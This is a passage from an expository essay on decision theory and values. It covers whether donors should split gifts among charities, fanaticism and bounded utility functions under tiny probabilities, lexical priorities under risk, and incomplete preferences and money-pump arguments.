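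If everyone followed this advice, donors as a group would still support many causes. Giving What We Can describes people filling one charity until it has no room for more money, then moving on to the next. In *Ozy vs. Scott on Charity Baskets* (2014), a debate between two bloggers, Ozy argues that most individuals should probably choose one charity, but that people who disagree will choose different ones, so a society of such donors would still pay for scientific research.

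Several of the argument's assumptions can fail. A gift may be large compared with a small charity's budget. A campaign group may gain political influence from each extra member, so that a donor's first $20 does more than the next $20. Some donors care about what they themselves have given as well as what the charities end up with.

Landsburg suspects that people who spread their gifts belong to this last group and want the satisfaction of having helped many causes. *Scattershot and Worthy Causes* (2006) objects that nothing in the argument justifies this charge. The objection seems right, because a donor might not have thought about the next dollar, or might dislike putting everything on one uncertain bet. Satisfaction and results are also hard to separate. As Econlib (2008) points out, people who give to feel better about themselves feel better only because they believe the gift improves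 the world.

*On giving to charity*, a reply to Landsburg, disputes the assumption that the total a person gives is fixed. In practice, a person may give to a second charity without giving less to the first. This describes donors fairly, but it doesn't justify splitting donations for someone who cares only about results. Even if the second gift is extra money, it would have done more good at the first charity. To justify sending it elsewhere, the donor needs a reason that applies only to the second charity, such as loyalty to a friend who asked.

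### Whether uncertainty is a reason to split

The most common reply is that nobody knows which charity is best. Investors spread their money because they face similar uncertainty, and donors might do the same. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, tests this reply with a donor who has $200 and two charities, A and B. Each $100 does 2 units of good if the charity is effective and 1 unit if it isn't, and a second $100 does as much as the first.

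Suppose charity A has a 0.6 chance of being effective and charity B has a 0.5 chance. Giving $200 to A has an expected value of 2 + 2(0.6) = 3.2, and giving it to B has an expected value of 3. Splitting the money equally has an expected value of 2 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 3.1, the average of the two, so a split can never beat the better charity in this setting. If the chances are equal, an expected utility maximizer is indifferent between all three options.

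Buchak identifies three changes that could make such a donor prefer to split the money. Each extra dollar might do less good. The project might be all-or-nothing, with each extra dollar adding less to the probability of success. Or, as James Snowden has pointed out, the charities might affect each other, as when one diagnoses a disease and the other cures it. Uncertainty alone wouldn't have this effect, because the donor has already included it in the expected values.

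Buchak's own theory permits splitting in more cases. She thinks a rational person may be risk-avoidant, giving extra weight to worse outcomes. To value a gamble, such a person counts the worst outcome in full and then adds each possible improvement, weighted by less than its probability, for example by the probability squared. If each charity has an independent 50% chance of being effective, giving everything to one is worth 2 + 0.5² · 2 = 2.5. Splitting is worth 2 + 0.75² · 1 + 0.25² · 1 = 2.625, since there is a 75% chance of at least 3 units and a 25% chance of 4. If exactly one of the charities must be effective, splitting guarantees 3 units and has a larger advantage. A risk-avoidant person might split even if B were slightly worse than A.

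This answer to Landsburg gives up expected utility maximization. Buchak's risk-avoidant agents can make the choices in Allais's example, which violate Independence. The argument for splitting is also less general than it seems, because the calculation assumes that the donor faces no other uncertainty. If she expects everyone else to give at least $200 more to A than to B, she should hedge the total by giving all her money to B. If A works as insurance against a disease that may already be spreading, she should give everything to A. If the background uncertainty is large enough and has the right shape, the charity with the higher expected value can offer a better chance of reaching any given level of total good, in which case even a cautious donor should give only to that charity.

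A donor who wants to be sure that her own money made a difference can ignore the background and still hedge. Buchak suggests that this may explain why people split small sums. But Landsburg assumed that donors have no such concern about their own contribution.

Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, rejects risk aversion in this setting. He argues that people may be cautious with their own welfare but should maximize expected welfare when they choose for others. An argument by Carlsmith and Balasubramanian in *Expected Utility Maximization* supports him. In Carlsmith's choice between saving one life for certain and a 1% chance of saving a thousand, if the one would be picked at random from the same thousand people, each of them has a 0.1% chance of being saved under the safe option and a 1% chance under the gamble, so they would all want the gamble. The argument is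 less direct for two charities, because A and B may help different people, and each group would prefer the charity that helps it. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian think it shouldn't matter who is saved, but that is a further moral claim.

They also treat saving ten lives as ten times as important as saving one. In a note, they acknowledge that such claims about value go beyond the formal theory. Someone whose utility rises more slowly than the number of lives saved could be just as consistent. Even that would give a small donor little reason to split her gift, because the gift barely changes the total number of lives saved.

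Another possible reason to split, according to Buchak, is ambiguity, which means not knowing the probabilities themselves. Suppose the donor knows that exactly one of the two charities is effective and that the probability that it is A is between 0.2 and 0.8, but nothing more precise. Giving everything to A has an expected value between 2.4 and 3.6, whereas splitting gives exactly 3. If she gives more weight to the low estimate than to the high one, she should split. But if the two unknown probabilities are unrelated, splitting does not reduce the ambiguity and cannot be better than both giving everything to A and giving everything to B.

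*Pragmatic Bayesian diversification of giving* proposes a simpler rule, which gives each charity a share equal to its probability of being the best, so a charity with a 5% chance gets 5% of the money. This limits the influence of extreme views that are probably wrong, but it ignores how much better the best charity would be. A charity with a 5% chance of being slightly better than the rest gets as much as one with a 5% chance of being a thousand times better. The paper leaves open whether the rule is justified.

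### Large donors and several worldviews

Snowden thinks the best reasons for splitting apply to large grant-making institutions. A foundation can give enough to change how much good its next dollar does, so the straight-line approximation fails. Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification* suggests that giving ten times as much to one area might do only twice as much good. If the first $1 million does one unit of good, the next $9 million adds only one more, a ninth as much per dollar. Another cause deserves the extra money if it would do even slightly more good per dollar than that. This is the equal-marginal-utility rule, and it requires no aversion to risk.

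*Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) explains how Open Philanthropy, a large funder that Karnofsky co-founded and that is now called Coefficient Giving, applied this reasoning. The organization faced disputes such as whether a chicken's welfare matters almost as much as a person's or hardly at all. It chose to put substantial resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible, where a worldview is a set of moral and factual beliefs that favours certain causes. Karnofsky writes that the organization aims to be risk neutral, because failing to do any good is not especially bad in the way that bankruptcy is for an investor. But it expected rapidly diminishing returns if it put everything into one cause.

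In 2018 Open Philanthropy described dividing its capital into "buckets", each of which would maximize impact according to one worldview. The size of a bucket would depend partly on how credible the worldview was. The organization, now called Coefficient Giving, still uses this approach. In 2026 it committed $1 billion to the recommendations of the charity evaluator GiveWell while expanding its work on AI and biosecurity.

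Diminishing returns can justify spreading money across worldviews, but they don't justify dividing it by credibility. If all the worldviews could be measured on a common scale, a maximizer would move money between them until the next dollar did equal good in each. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* explains that the organization doubts such a scale exists and accepts that it will therefore fail to maximize impact by any single standard. So its practice combines the equal-marginal-utility rule with a departure from maximizing one utility function.

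### Why a whole life is different

Landsburg doesn't recommend spending all one's leisure on golf. Two hours of golf meet much of a person's need for exercise, and then she may have something better to do. Any gift she can afford would meet a far smaller share of the need to end hunger.

The difference comes from scale. A small donor adds very little to what CARE already has, but she supplies nearly all the time that goes into her own friendships, because nobody else can see her friends for her. Her first few hours with them each week change her life much more than the fortieth does. Suppose she has 50 free hours a week, and her utility is the weighted sum of the logarithms of the hours she spends on friends, music, learning and volunteering, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. She should then spend 20 hours on friends, 15 on music, 10 on learning and 5 on volunteering. If returns were constant,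 she would spend all 50 with her friends.

Some parts of life do have increasing returns. Ten years in one profession usually get a person further than one year in each of ten professions, which is probably part of why someone may have a single career but several interests. She then chooses a corner solution for her working hours only and spends the rest of the week on other values.

This reasoning also requires her values to be about her own life. If she cares about friendship wherever it occurs, and no more about her own than anyone else's, her own evenings are a tiny part of the total. Like Landsburg's donor, she might then do best to put all her effort into one charity, in her case one for lonely people. The single-charity argument applies to any value so widely distributed that one person barely changes its level.

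Most people have values of both sorts, much like the woman with utility ln(1 + x) + 0.01y. A larger income would not make her spend less on her family, but a more effective charity might. If her gifts became ten times as effective, so that each unit of y added 0.1, she would cut x from 99 to 9. If they became a hundred times as effective, she would stop buying x. If her utility from x were ln x instead, x would shrink but never reach zero, because the first small amounts would be worth so much to her. Expected utility theory permits both functions, so how much of x she would give up depends on how she values its first units and on how effective her gifts can become.

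## Enormous stakes and absolute priorities

The woman who divided her money between her family and strangers knew how much good her gifts would do. If she doesn't know, the strangers' welfare can determine her choices even when she has almost no chance of helping them. Suppose an evening with her family is worth 1,000 units of utility, and a project she could work on instead has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing 10¹⁵ units of good for strangers. The project's expected utility is 10⁻⁹ · 10¹⁵ = 10⁶, a thousand times that of the evening. If she faces this choice every evening for 55 years, she will never spend an evening with her family, and the chance that any of her 20,000 attempts succeeds is about one in 50,000.

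This calculation depends on a prize worth 10¹⁵ units. If her utility function caps the contribution of strangers' welfare at 10⁵ units, the same chance is worth at most 10⁻⁹ · 10⁵ = 0.0001, and she stays with her family. A utility function is bounded above if there is some number that no outcome's utility exceeds. Without such a bound, any positive probability can matter, however small. For any certain utility u and any positive probability p, some prize is worth more than u/p, and a chance p of that prize has an expected utility greater than u. Philosophers call this pattern fanaticism. A fanatical agent prefers even the tiniest chance of a good to the certainty of a large one, if the uncertain good is large enough.

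A series of ordinary-looking gambles can lead to the same result. In *On expected utility, part 2*, Carlsmith prefers a coin toss that saves five people on heads to saving one person for certain, and a toss that saves fifteen to saving five for certain. Someone with both preferences should also prefer a 25% chance of saving fifteen to saving one for certain. If a large enough prize always justifies another coin toss, then after thirty tosses she should prefer about a one-in-a-billion chance of an enormous prize to saving one person for certain. Carlsmith gives this as one reason for his interest in bounded utility functions.

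### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Many philosophers treat fanaticism as an objection to any theory that implies it. Wilkinson (2020) accepts it in *In Defense of Fanaticism*. His main example is a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson argues that funding the research is better, without assuming that the donor should maximize expected value. He gives little weight to the intuition that preventing the death is better, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

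One of his arguments is about scale. If someone rejects fanaticism, then for some probability, say one in a billion, and some value v, a one-in-a-billion chance of any finite prize is no better than getting v for certain. Suppose such a chance of some prize is better than getting a smaller value for certain. If we multiply both the prize and the smaller value by the number that raises the smaller value to v, the gamble is no longer better, although the two options have the same structure as before.

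The opponent could avoid this by saying that no prize at a probability of one in a billion beats any certain value, however small. But then any sequence of probabilities from 1 down to one in a billion, with steps as small as we like, must contain two neighbours where an astronomical prize at the lower probability is no better than a trivial prize at the higher one. Otherwise we could move down the sequence, improving the gamble at each step, and reach a one-in-a-billion gamble that beats the certain value. So the opponent's judgements depend either on the scale of the prizes or on imperceptible differences in probability, and Wilkinson finds both more absurd than fanaticism.

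Someone with a bounded utility function accepts that the value of another unit depends on how many there already are. Wilkinson allows this for money or apples, since the hundredth apple may be worth less than the first, but not for moral value, where every unit is by definition worth the same.

Another argument concerns events that nobody can change, such as those of ancient Egypt. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* gives a version that uses a distant planet and needs only arithmetic. For example, suppose a woman can create one happy life on Earth for certain, or take a 1% chance of creating 111 happy lives. The planet, which she can't affect, has a 1% chance of containing no happy lives and a 0.9% chance for each number from 1 to 110. Her gamble succeeds exactly when the planet has none. The table gives the probability of each total for Earth and the planet together.

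| Happy lives in total | If she plays safe | If she gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.9% |
| each number from 2 to 110 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 111 | 0.9% | 1% |

The only effect of gambling is to move a 0.1% probability from a total of 1 to a total of 111. Anyone who prefers more happy lives to fewer should therefore gamble. If what happens on the planet doesn't affect what she should do on Earth, she should gamble whether or not the planet exists. With a longer list of possibilities for the planet, the argument works for any probability, however small.

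Wilkinson also varies the example by using the ancient Indus Valley, about which historians know less than they do about Egypt. If an opponent of fanaticism is uncertain in the right way about what happened there, she may have to prefer a risky option even though she knows that years of research would make her drop this preference, whatever she discovered.

Kosonen also explains why we should be wary of such arguments, which assume that we may ignore what we can't affect. If we extend this principle to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, it conflicts with the idea that a better chance of good things is better. The conflict arises in the St Petersburg game, where someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the game creates 2ⁿ happy lives. The expected number is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. A game that creates one life fewer in every case is worse.

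If we may ignore what we can't affect, two copies of the better game, one here and one far away, must be better than two copies of the worse game. But suppose the two better games depend on the same tosses, so that together they create 4, 8, 16 or more lives, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Suppose also that one of the two worse games creates its minimum of 1 life exactly when the other creates 3, 7, 15 or more. Together they then create 4, 8, 16 or more lives, with the same probabilities as the better pair. At least one of the two principles therefore fails in infinite cases, which makes it less clear how far to trust them in finite ones.

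Wilkinson's arguments are also of limited use to someone with many values, because he assumes that the value of an outcome is the total value of all the lives in it and sets aside theories with more than one kind of moral value. In the table, likewise, a life on the distant planet fully replaces a life on Earth. That may be right for strangers' welfare, but a woman who values evenings with her own family has no reason to think that happy evenings on another planet would replace them.

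### A choice between three unattractive options

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that any theory of risky choice that avoids fanaticism has other unwelcome consequences. In their example, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth 10 years with probability 0.999. The next offer is 100 years with probability 0.999², and the nth is 10ⁿ years with probability 0.999ⁿ. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and reduces its probability by only 0.1%, so the man keeps accepting. After 20,713 exchanges, his chance of living any longer is below one in a billion. He dies that night after 50,000 exchanges, which had reduced his chance to below one in 10²¹.

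The general argument goes as follows:

1. Start with the certainty of some prize.
2. Suppose that a large enough increase in the prize always makes up for a slight reduction in its probability. Then there is a slightly riskier gamble that is better than the certain prize, a slightly riskier one that is better than that, and so on.
3. A finite number of slight reductions can bring the probability down to any positive number.
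4. If preferences are transitive, the last gamble is better than the certain prize.

Beckstead and Thomas call anyone who accepts the second and fourth steps reckless, which is nearly the same as being fanatical in Wilkinson's sense. Anyone who rejects the second step is timid, meaning that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight reduction in its probability. The remaining option is to give up transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to do that, but they think a reader could reasonably become more confident in that option after seeing what the other two imply.

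An expected utility maximizer is reckless if her utility function is unbounded and timid if it is bounded. As an example of timidity, suppose the dying man gives x more years of happy life a utility of x/(x + 100), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. His expected utility is 0.9861 after four exchanges, 0.9940 after five and 0.9939 after six, so he stops at five, with a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years. He would refuse the sixth exchange even if the devil raised its prize without limit, because a 0.999⁶ chance of a utility of at most 1 is slightly worse than what he has. This seems a sensible place to stop. Beckstead and Thomas would reply that the next deal does look better than the last, and that a ceiling may be unusually easy to accept for years of life but is harder to accept for lives saved.

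Recklessness has odd consequences of its own. Someone with an unbounded utility function values a St Petersburg game above any prize it can yield. Whatever she wins, she would pay to exchange her winnings for a new game, and she knows this before the first toss. She will also prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to a guaranteed finite good, however large. Beckstead and Thomas imagine distant descendants who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. They can use their resources to build an excellent finite society or to keep looking for a way to achieve infinite value. If they are reckless, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search until they are completely certain that it will fail, and they may never reach that certainty.

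*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) responds to the paradox by treating decision theory as a tool that fails when values are huge, and that people can stop using without being irrational. This has some appeal, since nobody needs decision theory to turn down the devil's 50,000th offer, but the person holding the ticket still has to stop somewhere. Wherever he stops, he either refuses a deal that looks better than the one before or ranks the deals intransitively.

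### What a ceiling on utility costs and protects

A bounded utility function stops tiny chances from dominating, but it also affects choices with ordinary probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas give an example with a fair coin. If it lands heads, the first option gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life and the second gives 10⁸⁰. If it lands tails, the first gives an hour of misery and the second gives an hour and one second. If the utility of 10¹⁰ happy years is already very close to the upper bound, increasing them to 10⁸⁰ may add less utility than the extra second of misery takes away, and the maximizer chooses the first option.

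Maximizing a bounded utility function also means taking some long shots. Suppose historians in a nearly perfect society can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was terrible. If the past was good, utility is already near its upper bound, so a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. A policy that helps only a few people, and only if the theory is true, might then have the higher expected utility.

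A limit on utility is less plausible for bad things than for good ones. Another year of agony doesn't seem less bad because the victim has already had a thousand. Without a lower bound on utility, tiny chances of enormous suffering can dominate a person's choices, just as tiny chances of enormous good do.

Whether a ceiling protects a person's other values depends on where she puts it. Let f be the good of her family life and y the good she does for strangers. She could put one ceiling on the total, or a separate ceiling on each value:

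U = g(f + y)

U = g₁(f) + g₂(y)

where each g is a curve that keeps rising but levels off towards a limit. The first function changes only her attitude to risk. When outcomes are certain, it ranks them exactly as f + y does, so 10¹⁵ units for strangers would still outweigh her whole family life if she could be sure of getting them. The second function limits what strangers' welfare can ever outweigh. With a ceiling of 10⁵ on g₂ and evenings worth 1,000 each, it can never claim more than a hundred evenings.

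Even with a separate ceiling, any chance above 1% of doing the full 10⁵ units of good for strangers outweighs one evening at home. If g₂ measures how well strangers fare everywhere, what she owes them will depend on how many already live well in places she can't affect. This is Wilkinson's objection about ancient Egypt.

She also needs a ceiling on every value that could otherwise grow without limit. Beckstead and Thomas apply Harsanyi's theorem to someone who is unsure which theory of value is true. If that person's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' functions, with positive weights, and one of those functions is unbounded, the sum is unbounded too. That person is then reckless, however little weight the unbounded theory has. In the same way, if a woman's utility function has ceilings on friendship, music and learning but none on benefits to strangers, even a tiny chance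 of a large enough benefit to strangers will always outweigh the rest.

### Values that always come first

One value can also win every time without enormous stakes if a person gives it absolute priority. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith calls one moral requirement lexically prior to another if we must uphold the first however many times we have to violate the second. "Lexically" refers to the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. Many people would say, for example, that killing an innocent person is wrong no matter how many headaches it would prevent.

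Most real choices involve risk, so the ranking must be extended to cover it. The simplest way is to compare the probabilities that someone will die, and to consider anything else only if those are equal. Suppose a woman puts the lives of innocent people above music in this way, and driving to a concert adds one in ten million to the chance that she kills a pedestrian. She must stay at home, even if it would be the best concert of her life. If taking a bus is safer by one part in a trillion, she must take the bus. She still values music and would choose the concert in an exact tie, but two options almost never have exactly the same risk, so music will almost never affect what she does.

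Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that theories with this structure are in danger of becoming absurdly demanding, irrelevant or paradoxical. The concert is an example of absurd demands. She could avoid them by applying the priority only when she is certain that an act will kill someone, but she is hardly ever certain, so the priority would be almost irrelevant. The natural compromise is to apply it when the risk is high enough, which leads to the paradox.

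### Ignoring small probabilities

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, describe a skier who is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. A bystander can save them only by shooting him, and she doesn't know whether he is doing it on purpose. Suppose an absolute rule forbids any action with at least a 5% chance of killing an innocent person. If the chance that the skier is innocent is 4%, she may shoot. Now suppose there are two skiers on separate slopes, each threatening ten people and each with an independent 4% chance of being innocent. She may shoot either one alone, but the rule forbids her to shoot both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%.

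Lowering the threshold does not help. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and each act has half that chance of killing someone. The rule permits each act, but a million of them have about a 39% chance of causing at least one death. If she applies the threshold to the whole series instead, she has to decide which acts belong to it. A lifetime of driving might exceed the threshold even though no single trip does, and the rule would then forbid a trip today because of trips she expects to make in twenty years. An expected utility maximizer doesn't need to group her acts. She subtracts a little expected utility for each small risk, and over a million acts this adds up to a large reduction.

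Some philosophers still defend absolute priorities. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that such theories can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that absolutist theories can give enough guidance if agents may ignore sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. Smith combines thresholds of this kind with a separate utility for each level of priority and two conceptions of risk, and claims that the result avoids all the known problems. These proposals add to standard decision theory, so they don't make strict priority workable within it.

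Thresholds are just as awkward as a response to fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the result depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years is well above any sensible threshold, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability far below the threshold. If we ignore every one of them, the 50% chance is worth nothing.

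To repair this, they suggest ignoring the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. With a threshold of one in a million, a person would ignore the very best outcomes if their combined probability was below that, and likewise the very worst. This rule no longer depends on how finely she describes the outcomes. But it makes a chance just under one in a million of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives no better than a chance just over one in a million of creating one. If utility is unbounded, a chance slightly above the threshold can still outweigh any certain good. The woman would be safe from one-in-a-billion projects but not from those just above the threshold, and it is hard to believe that such a small difference in probability around the threshold matters so much.

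Caution about risk is not enough either. If the woman weights an improvement by its probability squared, as Buchak's risk-avoidant donor does, the one-in-a-billion chance of 10¹⁵ units is worth only 0.001 units, and she stays with her family. But Beckstead and Thomas observe that the weight stays above zero, so a large enough prize can offset the low probability. With a prize of 10²² units, the same chance is worth 10,000 units, and she leaves.

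People who want a strong priority for life can get much of it from a bounded utility function. Suppose one death has a disutility of 1,000, and n headaches have a total disutility of n/(n + 1,000,000), which never reaches 1. Then a certain death is worse than any number of headaches. But a one-in-10,000 chance of a death has an expected disutility of only 0.1, so it is worth accepting to prevent more than about 111,000 headaches. Barrington identifies a drawback of this approach too. Given modest further assumptions, the view that some amount of one good is better than any amount of another conflicts with the principle that we may ignore people whom our choice doesn't affect.

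A strict priority, by contrast, is incompatible with expected utility theory. Continuity requires some probability at which the woman is indifferent between a certain evening at home and a gamble between an evening at the concert and the death of an innocent person. If lives always come first, she prefers to stay home however small the chance of a death, so no such probability exists and no single utility function represents her preferences. She can give lives an enormous weight and still satisfy continuity, but she will then accept a small enough risk of a death to go to the concert.

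The four axioms allow unbounded utility for gambles with finitely many outcomes, but don't require it. If we add gambles such as the St Petersburg game, continuity also excludes unbounded functions. Someone who prefers any chance of playing the game, however small, to any finite prize violates continuity, because no probability of playing would make them indifferent between the two. One value can therefore outweigh the others at every probability only if its stakes are unbounded or the person gives it strict priority, and maximizing expected utility requires neither.

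## Values that cannot be measured on one scale

A woman who always puts lives before music violates continuity, but she can still compare any two options. When two options are good in very different ways, however, someone with many values may neither prefer one nor find them equally good. Such preferences violate completeness. No single utility function can represent them, because it would assign each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

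The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin is the usual source for the claim that human values cannot be measured on one scale. In his view, as Spizzirri (2026) summarizes it in *The Specification Trap*, liberty, equality, justice, mercy, loyalty and honesty have no common measure, and some conflicts between them can't be resolved without sacrificing something important. On this view, there are no right weights to assign to these values. Spizzirri concludes that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely.

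Differences in kind between values don't by themselves make options impossible to rank. Wang (2025) points out in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that the kind of incommensurability that conflicts with completeness is a relation between options. Apples and oranges differ in kind, yet a shopper may be exactly indifferent between a bundle of three apples and four oranges and a bundle of one apple and seven oranges. Similarly, friendship and music can be very different goods even though a person can rank one week against another. An argument against completeness therefore has to identify particular pairs of options that a person can't rank.

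People seem unable to rank some pairs of options, even as equally good. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) gives the example of someone who can either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. It also cites experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that real people have incomplete preferences. But a person who hesitates over emigrating might find the two lives equally good, so we need a way to tell a gap in her preferences from a tie.

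### The small-improvement argument

The standard test uses a case from Jean-Paul Sartre. During the Second World War, one of his students had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. As Wang describes the case, the student had well-informed estimates of what he could contribute to the war and how miserable his mother would be without him, and he still found neither option better. The argument then runs as follows:

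1. The student does not prefer joining to staying, or staying to joining.
2. Suppose that joining becomes slightly more attractive, because he could contribute a little more to the fight. He prefers this improved version of joining to the original.
3. If joining and staying were equally good to him, he would have to prefer the improved version to staying.
4. He doesn't. A little more success against the Nazis leaves him as torn as before.
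5. So joining and staying were not equally good to him, and he has no preference between them either.

If two options are exactly equally good, any improvement to one makes it better than the other. For example, if a commuter has two equally good routes to work and roadworks end on one, making it a minute faster, the commuter will take that route.

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treated this pattern as the mark of incommensurability. He also argued that some values depend on people refusing to compare them. Many people would be insulted by an offer of money to leave their husband or wife for a month, and Raz thought that someone who believes companionship can be exchanged for money doesn't understand what friendship is. If he is right, assigning friendship a price would destroy it, so his argument threatens the compatibility of utility functions and complex values more directly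 than the student's case does.

People who would refuse money to leave their spouse for a month may still accept a well-paid job that takes them away for as long, as Raz knew. A utility function can represent these people if it treats being paid to leave and leaving for work as different outcomes. That seems reasonable, since accepting money to leave implies something about the marriage that accepting the job does not. Raz's example gives people a reason not to think of friendship in terms of money, but it is weaker evidence that they can't rank whole outcomes that include both.

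### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

The fourth step is open to challenge. Suppose someone looks at two large jars of coins and can't tell which holds more money. Adding a penny to one jar won't help her tell, even though either one jar holds more or both hold the same amount. Similarly, one of the student's options might be better without his knowing which.

Wang replies that the choice would stay hard even if the student could predict exactly what he would achieve in the war and how his mother would fare. This addresses the view that he is ignorant of the consequences, but not the minority view that he is ignorant of how much each consequence matters. Wang acknowledges the minority view without arguing against it. The philosopher Ruth Chang tried to answer it with a case where ignorance is hard to believe. A person tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, and neither tastes better to her.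 A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better to her than the first cup of tea, but still no better than the coffee. It would be strange to tell her that either the coffee or the first cup of tea really does taste better to her and she has failed to notice.

If the student is only unsure whether the war deserves 40% or 60% of the weight, he can treat this like any other uncertainty. If he is equally confident in each and both values are on fixed scales, he would use the average, 50%, and have a single utility function again. He can't do this if he believes there is no correct weight, because he then has no possible correct weights to average.

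Others, including John Broome, think that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. Slightly improving the option of joining doesn't make it definitely better than staying, just as removing one hair from a borderline case doesn't make a man definitely bald. Chang objects that we can stipulate whether the man counts as bald and leave nothing unresolved, whereas stipulating an answer to the student's question leaves the real difficulty untouched. This may only show that the student's decision matters more than how we use a word.

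Chang herself thinks two options can be on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and a slightly more creative Michelangelo would not clearly surpass Mozart, so they are not equals. To show that they are still comparable, she introduces Talentlessi, a very bad painter who is certainly less creative than Mozart. She then imagines a series of painters from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last. It is hard to believe that one small step could turn a painter who is comparable with Mozart into one who isn't. So Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart, although none of the three usual relations holds between them.

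Chang's argument is weakest in its assumption about small steps. The same reasoning would show that a man with a full head of hair is bald, since adding one hair never seems to stop a bald man being bald. If "comparable" is vague, Chang's series proves less than it appears to. But for expected utility theory, it hardly matters whether the student's options are on a par or can't be compared at all, because both violate completeness.

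### A set of utility functions

We can give up completeness and keep the rest of the theory. Robert Aumann began the study of utility without completeness in 1962, and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the now standard result in 2004. Suppose a person's preferences among lotteries are transitive and satisfy Independence and a suitable form of continuity, but may leave some pairs of lotteries unranked. Then there is a set of utility functions such that she finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set. She leaves a pair unranked when the functions disagree about which lottery is better.

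We can model the student with two functions, 0.6w + 0.4m and 0.4w + 0.6m, where w scores what an option does for the war and m scores what it does for his mother. Both scores start at 0, and the ones below are invented.

| Option | War, mother | 0.6w + 0.4m | 0.4w + 0.6m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join | 10, 0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Join, slightly improved | 11, 0 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Stay | 0, 10 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Divide his time | 4.5, 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
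| Go into hiding | 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The functions differ on whether joining is better than staying, and the small improvement doesn't change that. He would prefer joining only if it scored at least 15 for the war, a 50% increase. But every function ranks going into hiding below both joining and staying, so he can rule it out. He cares about the war and his mother throughout, and neither value becomes a means to the other.

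Many options can remain if the agent rules out an option only when another one beats it on every function. Dividing his time remains, because joining doesn't beat it on the second function and staying doesn't beat it on the first. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) describes a stricter procedure that Isaac Levi proposed. The agent also considers every weighted average of the functions, and keeps only options that score highest on at least one function or average. This rules out dividing his time, since the better of joining and staying always scores at least 5. If several options remain, Levi's agent uses further values to choose among them.

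Spizzirri objects that such methods only postpone weighing values. When people act, they must still choose, whether by weighting their values implicitly, choosing arbitrarily or asking someone else. That is true, but the student is choosing only among options that his values don't rule out, so an arbitrary choice among them doesn't go against any of his values.

He could also adopt one of the two functions and maximize it. He would then never choose an option that he considers worse than another available one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that many decision theorists require only that a rational agent's preferences could be extended in this way into complete and coherent ones. So it is permissible for the student to maximize one utility function. But that function would misdescribe him, because he finds the choice hard, while a maximizer of 0.6w + 0.4m would join without hesitating.

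### Whether a trader could exploit the gaps

If incomplete preferences are irrational, the student should fill the gaps, and the conflict with expected utility theory disappears. The main argument that they are irrational is the money pump. Suppose a woman is offered a teaching job at £31,000 a year (A+). She has no preference between A+ and a place in an orchestra (B), or between B and the same teaching job at £30,000 (A), but she prefers A+ to A. If someone offers to exchange A+ for B, she may accept, since she doesn't prefer A+ to B. If someone then offers to exchange B for A, she may accept again, and she will have given up £1,000 a year for nothing.

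According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the most extensive version of this case is in Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book on money pumps. Gustafsson first argues for completeness and then uses it as a premise in his arguments for transitivity, continuity and Independence, so those arguments depend on the first.

This money pump is weaker than the one for circular preferences, in which the victim wants to make each trade. The woman with two job offers doesn't want to make either trade, though her preferences permit both. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, Elliott Thornley pointed out in 2023 that she can protect herself by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. If she gives up A+ for B, she then refuses A because it is worse than A+. Sami Petersen developed the idea into a formal rule for sequences of choices and showed that agents who follow it are safe from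 money pumps even with incomplete preferences.

If she knows which trades are coming and her preferences are transitive, the rule never forces her to act against her preferences, for example by keeping B when she would rather have something else. It would be a poor defence if it did. Before the first trade, she can check whether it leads to at least one result that is no worse than anything she could have had by refusing. If there is such a result, she can aim for it and will never have to reject it for something she likes less; otherwise, she refuses the trade.

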